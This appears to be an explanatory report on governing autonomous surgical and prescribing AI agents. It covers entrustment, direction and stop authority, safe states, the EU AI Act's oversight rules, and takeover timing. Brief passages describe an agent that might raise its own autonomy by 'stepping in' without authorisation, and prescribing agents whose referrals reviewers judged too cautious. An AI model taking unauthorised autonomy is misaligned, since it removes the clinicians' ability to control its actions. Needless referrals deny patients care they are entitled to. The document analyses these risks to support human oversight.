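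An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which should provide better evidence than any of these figures.

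The Utah Medical Board, the state's medical licensing board, learned of the pilot from the news. In an April letter calling for the pilot's suspension, the board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects or may no longer need the drug (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That answers the board's concern only for the first phase, and the company has always planned to go further. Bressman supports licensing AI, but *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), whose full title calls the pilot "a flawed regulatory playbook", urges readers to be wary of it.

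Utah has moved on to new prescriptions written by AI. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health began offering them for acne in October 2026, using eight creams and gels. Doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least a tenth of prescriptions each month.

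None of this brings Utah close to approving a surgical agent. The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo, and its pilots have so far excluded emergency and acute care. A pharmacist can question a wrong renewal and a patient can usually stop taking the drug, but a severed common bile duct doesn't grow back together. A state also can't waive the FDA's rules for surgical robots. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene with Doctronic, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but it has regulated surgical robots for decades.

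### The agent as a trainee

Hospitals also train surgeons by checking everything at first and less later. Medical educators use the term *entrustment* for the decision to let a trainee perform a task with a certain amount of supervision, based on the trainee's observed performance. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch education researcher, introduced the idea in 2005. On the usual scale, a trainee first watches, then acts with a supervisor in the room, then with one nearby, then alone, and finally supervises others. The American Board of Surgery adopted this approach in 2023 for 18 activities, including treating gallbladder disease.

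The approach has advantages for agents because it grants permission to perform a task instead of conferring a title, and it requires evidence from actual work. By this standard, SRT-H's results on eight pig gallbladders might justify letting it repeat the task under supervision, but not letting it operate on a patient.

Besides skill, supervisors consider whether a trainee is honest about mistakes and asks for help when a case is beyond their ability. An agent can similarly refer hard cases to a human, but someone can change how often it does so. After reviewers found some of Doctronic's referrals too cautious, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be sensible, and a supervisor might also tell an anxious trainee to call less often. But the trainee would still have to judge each case, and the supervisor wouldn't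 be selling the trainee's services. Utah tries to write its agreements so that companies gain nothing from referring fewer patients.

Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays a teaching surgeon for a trainee's operation only if the surgeon was present for its critical parts and immediately available for the rest. The surgeon decides which parts are critical, and most would surely include cutting the cystic duct. If the same rule applied to agents, the surgeon would have to stay while the agent cut it.

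The surgeon in the gallbladder case would have complied with this rule, since she was there and watching, but the agent still cut the wrong duct. Presence works better with a trainee because the surgeon can ask what the trainee thinks the structure is and hear doubt in the answer. A trainee who can't answer isn't allowed to cut. A hospital could require a similar exchange with an agent, which would have to identify both tubes and show its reasons before the clip applier moved.

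Kernbach and colleagues have proposed bringing humanoid robots into the operating room in stages, much as a trainee progresses. Current robots would have to start at the first stage. The one that tidied a mock operating room for Zhang and colleagues could handle only fairly large objects, and its motors could overheat. It would be suited to tidying up after the patient has left, when a dropped bottle would not hurt anyone. Handing instruments to a surgeon would require much finer control, and the robot would have to work around people who move unpredictably.

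An agent differs from a trainee in that a software update can change how it performs overnight, in every hospital that uses it. A record of 300 good operations would then belong to a version that no longer exists. The annual tests that Bressman and colleagues propose would be too infrequent for software that changes every month. A hospital could refuse updates until someone had tested them, but it would then also have to wait for corrections to known faults. The FDA already allows makers of AI devices to describe planned changes in advance and specify how they'll test them, which helps with changes the maker foresees. Shared software can also spread improvements. If one hospital finds that the agent misidentifies ducts in inflamed tissue, the developer may be able to fix the fault everywhere, whereas each surgeon has to learn the lesson individually.

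The other difference is that an agent's competence in one task is much weaker evidence of its competence in the next. A trainee who dissects carefully around the bile duct will probably be careful around an artery too, because both depend on the same understanding of anatomy and danger, but an agent may do well at one and badly at the other. In computer simulations, Zhang and colleagues' robot still completed 15 of 24 trials after they made it stop in the wrong place, but only 5 of 18 after they made it misjudge its first grasp. People who had watched it succeed wouldn't necessarily have predicted that. Utah's switch to counting renewals by drug group is a sensible response to the same problem, since a good record with blood pressure tablets is a poor guide to performance with antidepressants. The surgical equivalent would be to entrust an agent with each step and each kind of patient separately.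 That could take so many supervised operations that a hospital would struggle to complete them before the next update.

### Laws that reserve titles for humans

Some states restrict the use of health professional titles for AI. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends existing bans on posing as a licensed health professional to companies that develop or deploy AI. These companies can't advertise or design a system in a way that implies a licensed human is providing the care. Professional licensing boards can enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. Oregon's narrower HB 2748, from 2025, bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using the title of nurse or related titles such as nurse practitioner.

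Both laws restrict how an agent may be described, and neither limits the tasks it may perform. A hospital in Portland couldn't call its agent a nurse, but HB 2748 wouldn't stop the agent from counting swabs. AB 489 wouldn't stop an agent from clipping a duct in Los Angeles, although laws on devices and medical practice might. California's law is also unclear in some cases. Doctronic markets itself as an AI doctor, according to Bressman, and if it did so in California, a board would have to decide whether "AI" was enough to dispel the impression of a licensed human.

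The laws are worthwhile because patients may trust advice more when they think it comes from a nurse. But they leave another source of confusion. In Utah, Nolla's prescriptions carry a real clinician's name although no person writes them. Patients could reasonably assume from the name that a doctor considered their case, but after the first 100 patients, a doctor may not do so until the patient has already started using the face cream.

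### How anaesthetists set the terms for a machine

A regulator approved an earlier machine, Sedasys, made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. It gave the sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or a similar examination of the stomach. It monitored their breathing and oxygen, and prompted them through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If they stopped responding or their oxygen fell, it reduced or stopped the drug. This would have let a gastroenterologist and a nurse use propofol in routine cases without an anaesthetist in the room.

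The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's sedation machine. An FDA advisory panel voted in favour of it in 2009, but the agency rejected it the following year. The FDA approved Sedasys in 2013, but only for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults, and only with an anaesthesia professional immediately available. Hospitals therefore still had to pay for the specialist whose time the machine was supposed to save. Few bought it, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016.

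The anaesthetists who opposed Sedasys had a financial interest, but they also had a safety argument. Propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and somebody has to be able to rescue the patient when it does. In the main trial, by Daniel Pambianco and colleagues (2011), which involved 1,000 patients, those sedated with Sedasys had fewer and milder drops in oxygen. However, the trial compared the machine with older sedatives given by the examining doctor's team, so it didn't show that Sedasys was as safe as an anaesthetist giving propofol. Many doctors and patients also preferred deeper sedation than the machine could provide, which would have hurt sales even without the anaesthetists' opposition.

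The Cicero Institute, an American think tank, wants to limit this kind of professional influence. Its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that narrowed what medical AI may do, so that decisions would rest on safety data instead of "professional turf wars". But this requirement would make necessary rules, such as one that kept an agent away from inflamed gallbladders, as hard to pass as protectionist ones. Utah's experience suggests a better approach. After the dispute over Doctronic, the state set up a working group with the medical board and removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before receiving approval, and a doctor the board chose now oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

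Surgeons may resist a gallbladder agent less than anaesthetists resisted Sedasys, because the agent would work for them. Trainees would have more to lose, because they have to clip ducts themselves before anyone will entrust them with the job, and the agent would leave them fewer to clip.

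## Who may direct the agent, and whom it may direct

A hospital that entrusts an agent with clipping a duct must also decide who may tell it to begin. *Direction authority* is the recognised right to give the agent a task, change that task or set its level of autonomy. The ability to control the agent does not confer this right. A company engineer, for example, can change what the agent does by updating its software, but has no right to direct a patient's care. The right to pause or override the agent is separate, and more people may need it.

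Settling who may direct the agent, and whom it may direct, involves four decisions. The table shows who would make each one in an American hospital under present arrangements, which were designed for human staff and simpler machines.

| Decision | Who would make it | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the agent | Hospital leaders or a committee in general; the surgeon and patient in each case | Whether a hospital may press a reluctant surgeon to use it |
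| What level of autonomy it gets | The manufacturer sets the options, the hospital may limit them, and the surgeon chooses | Whether the agent may change its own level |
| Which task it does next | The surgeon, for work on the patient | How large a task may be, and who directs agents that do nurses' work |
| Whose instruction wins in a conflict | The staff, by talking to each other | What the agent does before they agree |

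Hospitals have the most guidance on whether to use an agent. In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advise each hospital to have a formal group that selects AI tools, manages their risks and oversees them in use. The group should include someone with technical expertise and keep the hospital's board informed. The guidance is voluntary, and none of its seven headings concerns who commands an agent during an operation.

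Medicare's rules address that question more directly. A hospital that takes part in Medicare must ensure that all care is given by a practitioner with privileges or follows such a practitioner's orders, according to NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020). Everything the agent does to a patient should therefore follow from a clinician's order, but the rule doesn't specify how detailed that order must be. In the gallbladder case, the surgeon's order let the agent choose which tube to clip. If she had ordered it to clip the tube she was pointing at, she would have made that choice herself. A hospital could require orders this specific before any irreversible cut and allow broader ones for other tasks, such as holding tissue out of the way.

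Nurses already direct some of the work in the operating room. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) allows technicians to serve as scrub nurses under a registered nurse's supervision. The same nurse could reasonably supervise a robot that passed instruments. If the surgeon asked for scissors while the robot was counting swabs, the nurse would decide whether it should finish counting first.

The level of autonomy is harder to assign because software may change it during the operation. In *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues expect surgeons to choose which steps to delegate based on their experience, the difficulty of the case and the patient. They also describe robots that defer to the surgeon when uncertain, or step in when a movement needs great precision. Stepping in needs much stricter limits than deferring because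 it increases the robot's autonomy rather than reducing it, possibly without anyone having authorised the increase.

The surgeon in charge can also change. The American College of Surgeons' *Statement of Principles Underlying Surgeon Responsibility Toward the Patient* (2026) recognises that one surgeon may not take part at every point in a patient's care. If a second surgeon takes over halfway through an operation, the staff will know whom to ask, but the agent might still accept commands only from the surgeon who has left.

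### The argument for keeping the surgeon in command

Granados and colleagues expect AI to become better than surgeons at predicting how an operation will turn out, but they still want surgeons to make the decisions because of liability, unusual cases and knowledge of context.

On liability, they worry that if AI makes decisions while humans remain in the room, it will be unclear whether the human, the algorithm or the manufacturer caused an error. Putting the surgeon in charge at least gives everyone an identifiable person to ask about it. It also fits the profession's own principles. In a statement quoted by the American Hospital Association (2016), the American College of Surgeons held the primary surgeon "personally responsible for the patient's welfare throughout the operation". *The Captain of the Ship Doctrine* (2019) recounts that a Pennsylvania court went further in 1949 by comparing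 the surgeon to a ship's captain. But the worry about liability is a reason to have a clear rule, and a law that made manufacturers answer for an agent's choices could be just as clear.

Unusual cases are a stronger reason to keep a human in command. Software that learns from past operations is likely to struggle in emergencies, with unusual anatomy and in procedures nobody has tried before. SRT-H's developers, for example, excluded specimens with abnormal anatomy from its training data. But a human in command helps only if someone notices that the case is unusual, and the surgeon in the gallbladder case didn't.

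Granados and colleagues also argue that authority in the operating room developed around surgeons because they generally have the best access to what is happening and understand it best. This is convincing about the tissue and the plan, because the surgeon did the dissection and knows what the patient agreed to, but less so about the patient's circulation, which the anaesthetist watches continuously. The argument is therefore stronger for the surgeon's command over what to cut than for command over everything in the room.

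Their remedy is for the AI to produce several options for the next step, each with a probability of a good outcome and a confidence interval showing how uncertain that estimate is. The surgeon selects an option, changes it if necessary and has it carried out, and the rest of the team then receives instructions based on that decision. Before the wrong cut, the screen might have listed clipping the tube, dissecting further or switching to open surgery. The surgeon would have had to choose one, which takes more thought than letting a moving instrument continue.

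The probabilities could still mislead her. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent identifies the duct correctly in 98 per cent of ordinary gallbladders but only 80 per cent of inflamed ones, and that one gallbladder in ten is inflamed. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80, or about 96 per cent. If the screen shows that average while she operates on an inflamed gallbladder, she sees an implied 4 per cent risk of error when the real risk is 20 per cent. The confidence interval might not help, because thousands of ordinary cases could make it very narrow.

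Designers also have to decide what counts as a good outcome. If the agent treats ten extra minutes of dissection and a severed bile duct as equally bad, it may recommend a small risk of severing the duct to avoid a large risk of the delay.

### Who should see the agent's doubts

Granados and colleagues would also restrict information by role, limiting operational information to the core decision-makers. They fear that giving everyone the AI's view at once would disrupt authority and communication at critical moments, and they point out that judging an AI's recommendation takes considerable expertise.

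This is hard to reconcile with their own warning that catastrophes can follow when surgeons ignore their colleagues. They also want AI to give people other than surgeons evidence that helps them speak up, and they favour anything that tells the whole team what is happening and what may happen next. If only the surgeon can see the agent's evidence, a nurse can't use it to support an objection.

Suppose the agent had rated the tube as only slightly more likely to be the cystic duct than the common bile duct. If the nurse had seen that figure on a screen, she could have cited it in support of her own doubt. As it was, she had only her own reading of the image to set against the surgeon's judgement, and the machine was already moving.

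Restricting information could also discourage people from talking. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, cite research in which people in teams with an AI fell back on brief exchanges about the task. They add that the AI may have useful information that never comes up because nobody knows to ask for it. The research concerned creative work under time pressure, so it is only suggestive for surgery. Still, a nurse who doesn't know that the agent is unsure has no reason to ask about it.

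A better arrangement would let only the surgeon select an option, but show everyone which structure the agent intended to clip, how confident it was and any warning that applied to the patient. Some filtering by role would still make sense, since a nurse counting swabs doesn't need to see five alternative dissection plans. A simulation could test this by comparing how often nurses objected when the agent was about to clip the wrong duct, and how often the surgeon changed the plan, under each arrangement.

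### Whether an agent may tell people what to do

Machines already give people instructions in emergencies. A public defibrillator tells bystanders to stand clear before it delivers a shock, and they do so without thinking that it outranks them. They have good reason to believe the warning, and medical experts approved the procedure.

An agent doesn't need authority to warn someone, since the person can still decide what to do. It can also ask for help with a task that a human has ordered. If it runs out of clips, the nurse loads more because the surgeon wants the duct clipped. A command is different because the person has to obey it even if they disagree. An agent that can't answer for the consequences shouldn't have the power to give commands on its own authority, though a hospital could adopt a protocol that requires staff to respond to certain alerts.

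In *Construction and prototype effect evaluation of a multi-agent collaborative system*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to keep this distinction in software for operating-room nurses in China. They matched five software agents to nursing posts. One helps the head nurse with the schedule, one tracks instruments and supplies, one monitors vital signs and equipment, and one checks whether staff follow procedure. The fifth passes information between the others and turns written or spoken requests into tasks. The agents propose and the nurses decide and act, so these aren't autonomous clinical agents in the sense used for surgery.

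The system's language models extract concepts and relationships from nursing documents, which lets it show the basis for a suggestion. Other programs learn from hospital records to predict how long operations will take and which supplies they will need. Nurses see the suggestions on a screen, alongside a log of requests and tasks passed between them and the agents.

Li and colleagues ran four simulated problems 20 times each. Three experienced head nurses scored the suggestions without knowing where they came from.

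| Simulated problem | Workable plans in 20 runs | Average time to produce a plan | Head nurses' score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations competing for equipment or supplies | 19 | 28.7 seconds | 4.4 |
| An emergency operation added to the schedule | 18 | 22.3 seconds | 4.2 |
| Equipment failure during surgery | 17 | 35.1 seconds | 4.1 |
| Several specialties operating together | 18 | 41.6 seconds | 4.3 |

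Only two runs separate the best success rate from the worst, so the differences mean little. Li and colleagues didn't compare the system with a head nurse working alone, and no patients took part. The three failures in the equipment test matter more for the question of authority, because a nurse with the final say has to recognise which plans won't work, perhaps while a machine the patient depends on is failing.

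After trying the prototype, 86 nurses gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.32 out of 5. The survey was also supposed to cover their "sense of system control", the measure most relevant to whether they felt in charge, but the results table has no score for it.

Keeping final judgement with nurses is also complicated because the procedure-checking agent flags possible lapses, including the nurses' own, and the system reports compliance rates to managers. A nurse might follow a poor suggestion to avoid having to justify ignoring it. If hospitals want her judgement to be final, they should let her record her reasons for ignoring a suggestion and make sure that managers read them.

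Software that only advises can still divide a team. Shaikh and Eppich imagine a neurosurgical operation in 2030 in which a system that has analysed the patient's brain scans recommends a course of action, and some of the team disagree. They say the team could err by accepting the advice without enough scrutiny, relying on it when it adds nothing, or rejecting it when it would help. They propose simulations with deliberate AI errors, so that staff can practise overruling the system without harming anyone. A briefing beforehand would explain the system's role and known limits. Existing ways of scoring operating-room teamwork don't measure how well people make such decisions, so researchers would need new ones.

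Shaikh and Eppich don't say whose view should prevail. The surgeon should usually decide what to do to the tissue, but the others will be tempted to treat the AI's advice as a vote. If the AI agrees with the nurse, the surgeon may seem outnumbered two to one. That agreement adds evidence if the AI has used a brain scan that the nurse hasn't seen. If it has only interpreted the same blurred picture as the nurse, it may be making the same mistake.

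The gallbladder case could also happen in reverse, with the surgeon about to cut a tube by hand and the agent warning that it is the common bile duct. A hospital could require her to answer aloud before going on. She could still disagree, but she couldn't miss or ignore the warning. The same rule should apply when a nurse raises the concern, or the hospital would be giving the software's warnings more weight than the nurse's.

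### When the surgeon and the anaesthetist disagree

Suppose the agent has clipped the cystic artery and is about to cut it when the patient's blood pressure begins to fall. The anaesthetist wants the agent to pause. Surgeons inflate the abdomen with carbon dioxide during keyhole surgery, and the pressure can reduce blood flow back to the heart, so the anaesthetist may need the surgeon to let some gas out. The surgeon thinks the agent will finish in a minute and tells it to continue.

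Both doctors would normally have privileges, so Medicare's rule about orders doesn't settle which one the agent should obey. The University of Washington's *Interdisciplinary Team Issues*, a set of ethics teaching cases, is more helpful. In one case, the anaesthetist prefers an epidural for pain relief, but the surgeon says the patient is not to have one. The anaesthetist doesn't have to take that as an order. In another, a surgeon decides during a minor operation to remove the patient's uterus, which she may not have consented to. The anaesthetist can stop the operation and may have a duty to do so.

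In both cases, the anaesthetist should first talk to the surgeon. In the second case, the team could also consult the hospital's lawyers and ethics committee before going ahead. But falling blood pressure may leave only a minute or two, and an agent that keeps working during the discussion is in effect following the surgeon's decision.

The simplest rule would be for the agent always to obey the surgeon. Everyone would know what the agent was going to do, but the person who knew less about the patient's circulation would make the final decision. Obeying the most recent instruction would be worse, because each doctor could cancel the other's order by repeating their own. A rule that always favoured holding could also harm the patient. If the agent had torn the artery before clipping it, the bleeding could be causing the fall in pressure, and placing the clip would be part of the treatment.

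Authority should therefore depend on what the disagreement is about. When the anaesthetist calls for a hold because of the patient's circulation, the agent should hold as soon as it can do so without leaving a vessel bleeding. The surgeon could object by describing something in the operative field that makes waiting more dangerous. If the artery were clipped but uncut, she would have no such reason and the agent would wait, but if it were torn, the agent would place the clip first. The agent would be following an arrangement the doctors had made in advance, so it wouldn't have to judge which of them was right about the patient.

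Granados and colleagues propose limiting voice commands to privileged users, partly to prevent accidental activation. If the system recognises only the surgeon's voice, the anaesthetist has to persuade the surgeon to give a command, so whoever chose that setting has given the surgeon the final say in any dispute between them. They also expect experts outside the room to be able to interact with the operation. An expert in another city may know the anatomy better than anyone present, but could easily be unaware that the anaesthetist has just asked for a pause.

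The team could settle these permissions at the checklist pause before the first incision. They would need to agree on who directs the agent, what the anaesthetist can ask of it and who takes over if the surgeon leaves.

### Who should write the rules

A 2026 commentary in JAMA Surgery argues that surgeons must lead the governance of AI in the operating room. It criticizes current rules for not defining what human oversight means when people have seconds to decide. It predicts that if surgeons stay out of the discussion, engineers, administrators and regulators will write the rules, which could lead to unfair liability, uneven training, weaker surgical skills and less professional independence.

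One practical reason this could happen, according to the commentary, is that many surgical societies have no permanent contact with regulators, while developers and hospital administrators "maintain constant presence" (quoted in Congdon, 2026, *AI in the OR*). Congdon also reports a concern that hospitals will standardise the use of autonomous systems to treat more patients, leaving surgeons less freedom to use their judgement. A surgeon who thought an inflamed gallbladder unsuitable for the agent might then have to justify operating by hand.

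Other surgeons have taken a similar position. Jacobs (2025), in *Surgeons Should Be "At the Table" in This AI Era*, warns that if surgeons don't take the lead, others will define what successful surgery is. A report described by Periop Leader (2025) calls for surgeons to be the final arbiters of AI-assisted technology in their patients' care. *Governance Framework for Safe and Ethical Implementation* (2026) presents 19 items that an expert panel agreed on for AI decision support in surgery. However, an agent that acts needs rules that advisory software doesn't.

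In *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, Singer (2026) accepts much of the commentary's account of the problem but rejects its solution. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that giving surgeons control would replace one set of insiders with another. He points to laws that limit what nurse practitioners may do, often with little evidence that patients benefit. He would rather let patients accept or decline AI-assisted care, require developers to disclose what their systems can and can't do, and make people liable for the decisions they control. Surgical societies could still assess products, but as one source of advice among several.

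Singer is right to be wary of professional self-interest, which the history of the Sedasys sedation machine also illustrates. Surgeons may benefit from using robots as well as from resisting them. Jacobs cites a 2026 study that found industry payments to surgeons were associated with greater use of robotic surgery. This is a reason not to let surgeons alone decide when hospitals should use agents, although the association doesn't show that the payments caused the greater use.

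Singer's alternative works best for deciding whether to use an agent at all. A patient can refuse one in advance, or agree to it only at a certain level of autonomy. But the patient is unconscious when the surgeon and the anaesthetist disagree, and someone's instruction must take priority. Holding whoever controls the agent liable doesn't settle whose instruction that is, because someone must first decide who has control.

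Surgeons should have the main say over which steps are safe to delegate, since they understand the anatomy and what can go wrong. Anaesthetists and nurses should have an equal part in writing the rules for conflicts within the team, because surgeons would otherwise be setting the limits of their own authority. The hospital should adopt the result before the agent is in use.

Hospitals may not have enough control over agents to enforce such rules. Tanner reported in October 2026 that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, had described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control agents and be responsible for them. Anderson said hospitals are worried about using agents in high-risk work, and especially about agents acting outside the hospital's protected systems and exposing patients' records. He was speaking about healthcare in general,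 and this is one person's account of mostly private negotiations.

For a surgical agent, the dispute would probably centre on updates, since the developer writes them and the hospital has to rely on the updated agent. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to discuss who is responsible for monitoring when they negotiate a contract, and to keep a clear channel for suppliers to report changes. A surgical contract could go further and let the hospital refuse untested updates.

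In the gallbladder case, the manufacturer's warning reached the hospital but not the surgeon. The hospital could have prevented the agent from starting on an inflamed gallbladder until she confirmed that she had read the warning.

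## Who may stop the agent, and whether stopping is safe

The scrub nurse in the gallbladder case saw the mistake before the clip closed, but she could only speak. She lacked *stop authority*, the recognised right to pause the agent, override it or withdraw it from use. With that right and a control within reach, she might have saved the patient's bile duct. But a surgical robot can also do harm by stopping at the wrong moment, so a hospital can't simply give staff a stop button.

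"Stopping" the agent can mean any of four acts, which require different skills and permission. The table shows the likely situation in a hospital that has an agent but no policy on stopping it.

| Act | Who could do it technically | Who would have the authority | Who would dare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing a movement | Anyone who can reach a stop control, or whose voice the system accepts | The surgeon; for everyone else it would be unclear | The surgeon; a nurse or trainee only if the surgeon had welcomed it before |
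| Overriding a decision, such as which duct to clip | Anyone whose commands the agent accepts | The surgeon, for decisions about tissue | The surgeon, and perhaps a second surgeon |
| Taking over the task | Someone with the skill, and with instruments ready | A surgeon with privileges for the operation | A surgeon who still does the operation by hand |
| Withdrawing the system from the hospital | The hospital's technicians or the manufacturer | Hospital leaders, the manufacturer or a regulator | Leaders whose operating lists don't depend on it |

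The nurse only needed to pause the agent, which she could do without knowing which tube was the cystic duct or being able to clip it herself. A pause gives the surgeon more time to look without overruling anyone. The fair objection that a nurse isn't qualified to overrule a surgeon about anatomy therefore applies to letting her override the decision, not to letting her pause the agent.

### Why a halted robot may not be safe

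Emergency stop buttons are familiar from factories, where a half-welded car door can wait until an engineer arrives. A bleeding patient can't.

Suppose someone stops the agent while its clamp is closed on an artery. Opening the clamp could cause disastrous bleeding, but keeping it closed cuts off blood to whatever the artery supplies. This hardly matters if it is the cystic artery, which supplies the gallbladder, because the gallbladder is being removed anyway. But if the agent has clamped an artery to the liver by mistake, part of the liver is deprived of arterial blood while the staff discuss what to do. Neither keeping the clamp closed nor opening it is reliably safe until someone identifies the artery.

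A *safe state* is an arrangement of robot, instruments and tissue that can stay as it is without harming the patient while people decide what to do. It differs from one step of the operation to the next.

| What the instrument is doing | What happens if it freezes | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through open space | Usually nothing | Stay still |
| Holding the gallbladder aside | The grip may tear the organ if the patient moves | Hold gently until a person takes over |
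| Clamping an artery | No bleeding, but the tissue beyond gets no blood | Stay closed until a surgeon has identified the vessel and has a clip ready |
| Closing a clip on a duct | The clip may be too loose to hold but tight enough to bruise | Open the jaws if the clip hasn't gripped; otherwise leave it to the surgeon |
| Cutting with electric current | The tip may keep burning one spot | Switch off the current, then back away |

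Machinery standards distinguish several kinds of stop by how the machine controls its motion and whether its motors keep their power, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through robots. One kind cuts the power at once, another brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power, and a third halts it but leaves the power on. Cutting the power is a poor choice for an arm gripping an artery, because the grip might loosen. Leaving the power on preserves the grip but keeps the motors connected to software that may be causing the problem.

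When someone stops the robot, it seems better for it to freeze with the cutting current off, and retreat to a safe position only if the surgeon asks, than to retreat automatically. A retreat is a new movement, planned by the software that someone has just stopped trusting, and an agent that has misidentified a duct may also misjudge what lies behind its instrument.

Some moments are much better for stopping than others. SRT-H's home position, where its instrument touches nothing, would be a good place to wait for permission to cut. A cut duct needs repair, whereas a surgeon can usually remove a misplaced clip, although the clip may have bruised the duct.

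### Recovering after a stop

Sometimes the agent can continue after brief human help. *STITCH* (2024) describes a suturing robot that could request a supervising surgeon's intervention up to twice in a trial. The surgeon made one movement to return the workspace to a safe configuration, then immediately gave control back. Other errors, such as leaving the needle in the wound or becoming dangerously entangled in the thread, ended the trial.

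If the agent can't continue, the surgeon has to finish by hand, either through the same small incisions or by opening the abdomen, which surgeons call conversion. It helps to decide beforehand what will trigger conversion. The *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals in live animals, performed with a humanoid robot that surgeons controlled from a console. It set three criteria for conversion: unstable circulation, too poor a view or too little room to continue safely, and a technical limitation of the robot. A hospital with an autonomous agent might add a fourth criterion, a dispute about the anatomy that nobody can settle from the screen.

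Everyone in the room has a job when the team converts to open surgery. Someone has to free the tissue from the instruments and move the robot's arms away. The da Vinci robot comes with a small hand tool for opening an instrument's jaws if the robot fails while gripping something, and the staff have to know where it is. The scrub nurse needs instruments for open surgery, already counted, and the anaesthetist has to prepare for a larger wound. The surgeon has to know how to do the open operation, which younger surgeons may rarely have done because most gallbladders are now removed by keyhole surgery.

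### What the standards and the AI Act require

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes the main safety standards for electrical medical equipment. Stopping such equipment can be dangerous, so the general standard, IEC 60601-1, requires that using an emergency stop, where there is one, must not create a further mechanical hazard. IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for the basic safety and *essential performance* of surgical robots. Essential performance means any function whose loss would expose the patient to unacceptable risk. Keeping hold of an artery could be one such function.

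IEC 60601-1-10 covers physiologic closed-loop controllers, which measure something in the body and adjust treatment in response. It includes a *fallback mode*, a defined way of working that the device switches to when it can't control the treatment properly. For example, an automated insulin pump that loses its glucose readings can go back to a preset rate, which is roughly right for a while. An agent that clips ducts would fall outside this standard because it doesn't regulate anything in the body, though one that adjusted the gas in the abdomen to the patient's blood pressure might fall within it. Clipping also has no equivalent of the preset insulin rate. No preset movement of a clip applier is roughly right for every patient, so the fallback has to be a person.

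The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 14 doesn't define a safe state for particular machines, so the makers of the gallbladder agent would have to define one for each step of the operation. Being able to reverse an output is of little use after the agent has cut the duct, so in surgery the override has to come before the cut.

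Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from their faces. With some exceptions for police and border control, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no such rule for identifying a duct, although a mistake there may be harder to correct. A hospital could voluntarily require the same confirmation before a cut.

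These rules don't yet bind surgical robots. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act under which most of its rules wouldn't apply to them directly. The EU's Council and Parliament rejected the proposal in May 2026 when they agreed on the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. They postponed the rules instead. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date the rules start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the law firm CMS. Under *Article 113* of the Act, the duties of hospitals that use such systems begin on the same day.

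The content could still change before then. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee called for removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the law on medical devices, and for the Commission to write rules specifically for AI devices (Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). It also wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. This is a negotiating position, so the 2028 date stands for now.

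### How long a takeover takes

In a *takeover*, control passes from the agent to a human during a task. Suppose an instrument moves at 5 mm per second and the surgeon needs two seconds to take control. If the instrument keeps moving during that time, it travels 10 mm, more than the width of a healthy common bile duct.

The two-second figure is an assumption, and few measurements from surgery exist. A 2022 review, *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, calls time the most crucial factor in a handover but found that researchers rarely assess how well surgical systems hand over control. When the system starts the handover, it has to recognise the problem, alert the surgeon as early as possible and give up control safely. When the surgeon starts it, the system has to give up control as quickly as possible.

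The closest measurement comes from an industrial robot that tightens bolts. Over 20 trials in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator took between 3 and 10 seconds to get from stopping the robot to controlling it by hand. An instrument moving at 5 mm per second would travel 15 to 50 mm in that time, but this robot had already stopped. This is a good reason to separate pausing from taking over, because after a pause the slow part of a takeover happens while the instrument is still. In the one failed trial, the robot collided with itself and the operator did not notice, which suggests that a person who has just taken control may not know enough about the machine's position.

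Studies of self-driving cars usually measure takeover time from the car's request until manual driving begins, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites an average reaction time of about 2.72 seconds. In its tests of two real cars in situations they couldn't handle, the warnings came only about half a second before the car left its lane. A surgical agent that asked for help as its clip was closing would likewise formally hand over control, but too late for the surgeon to use it.

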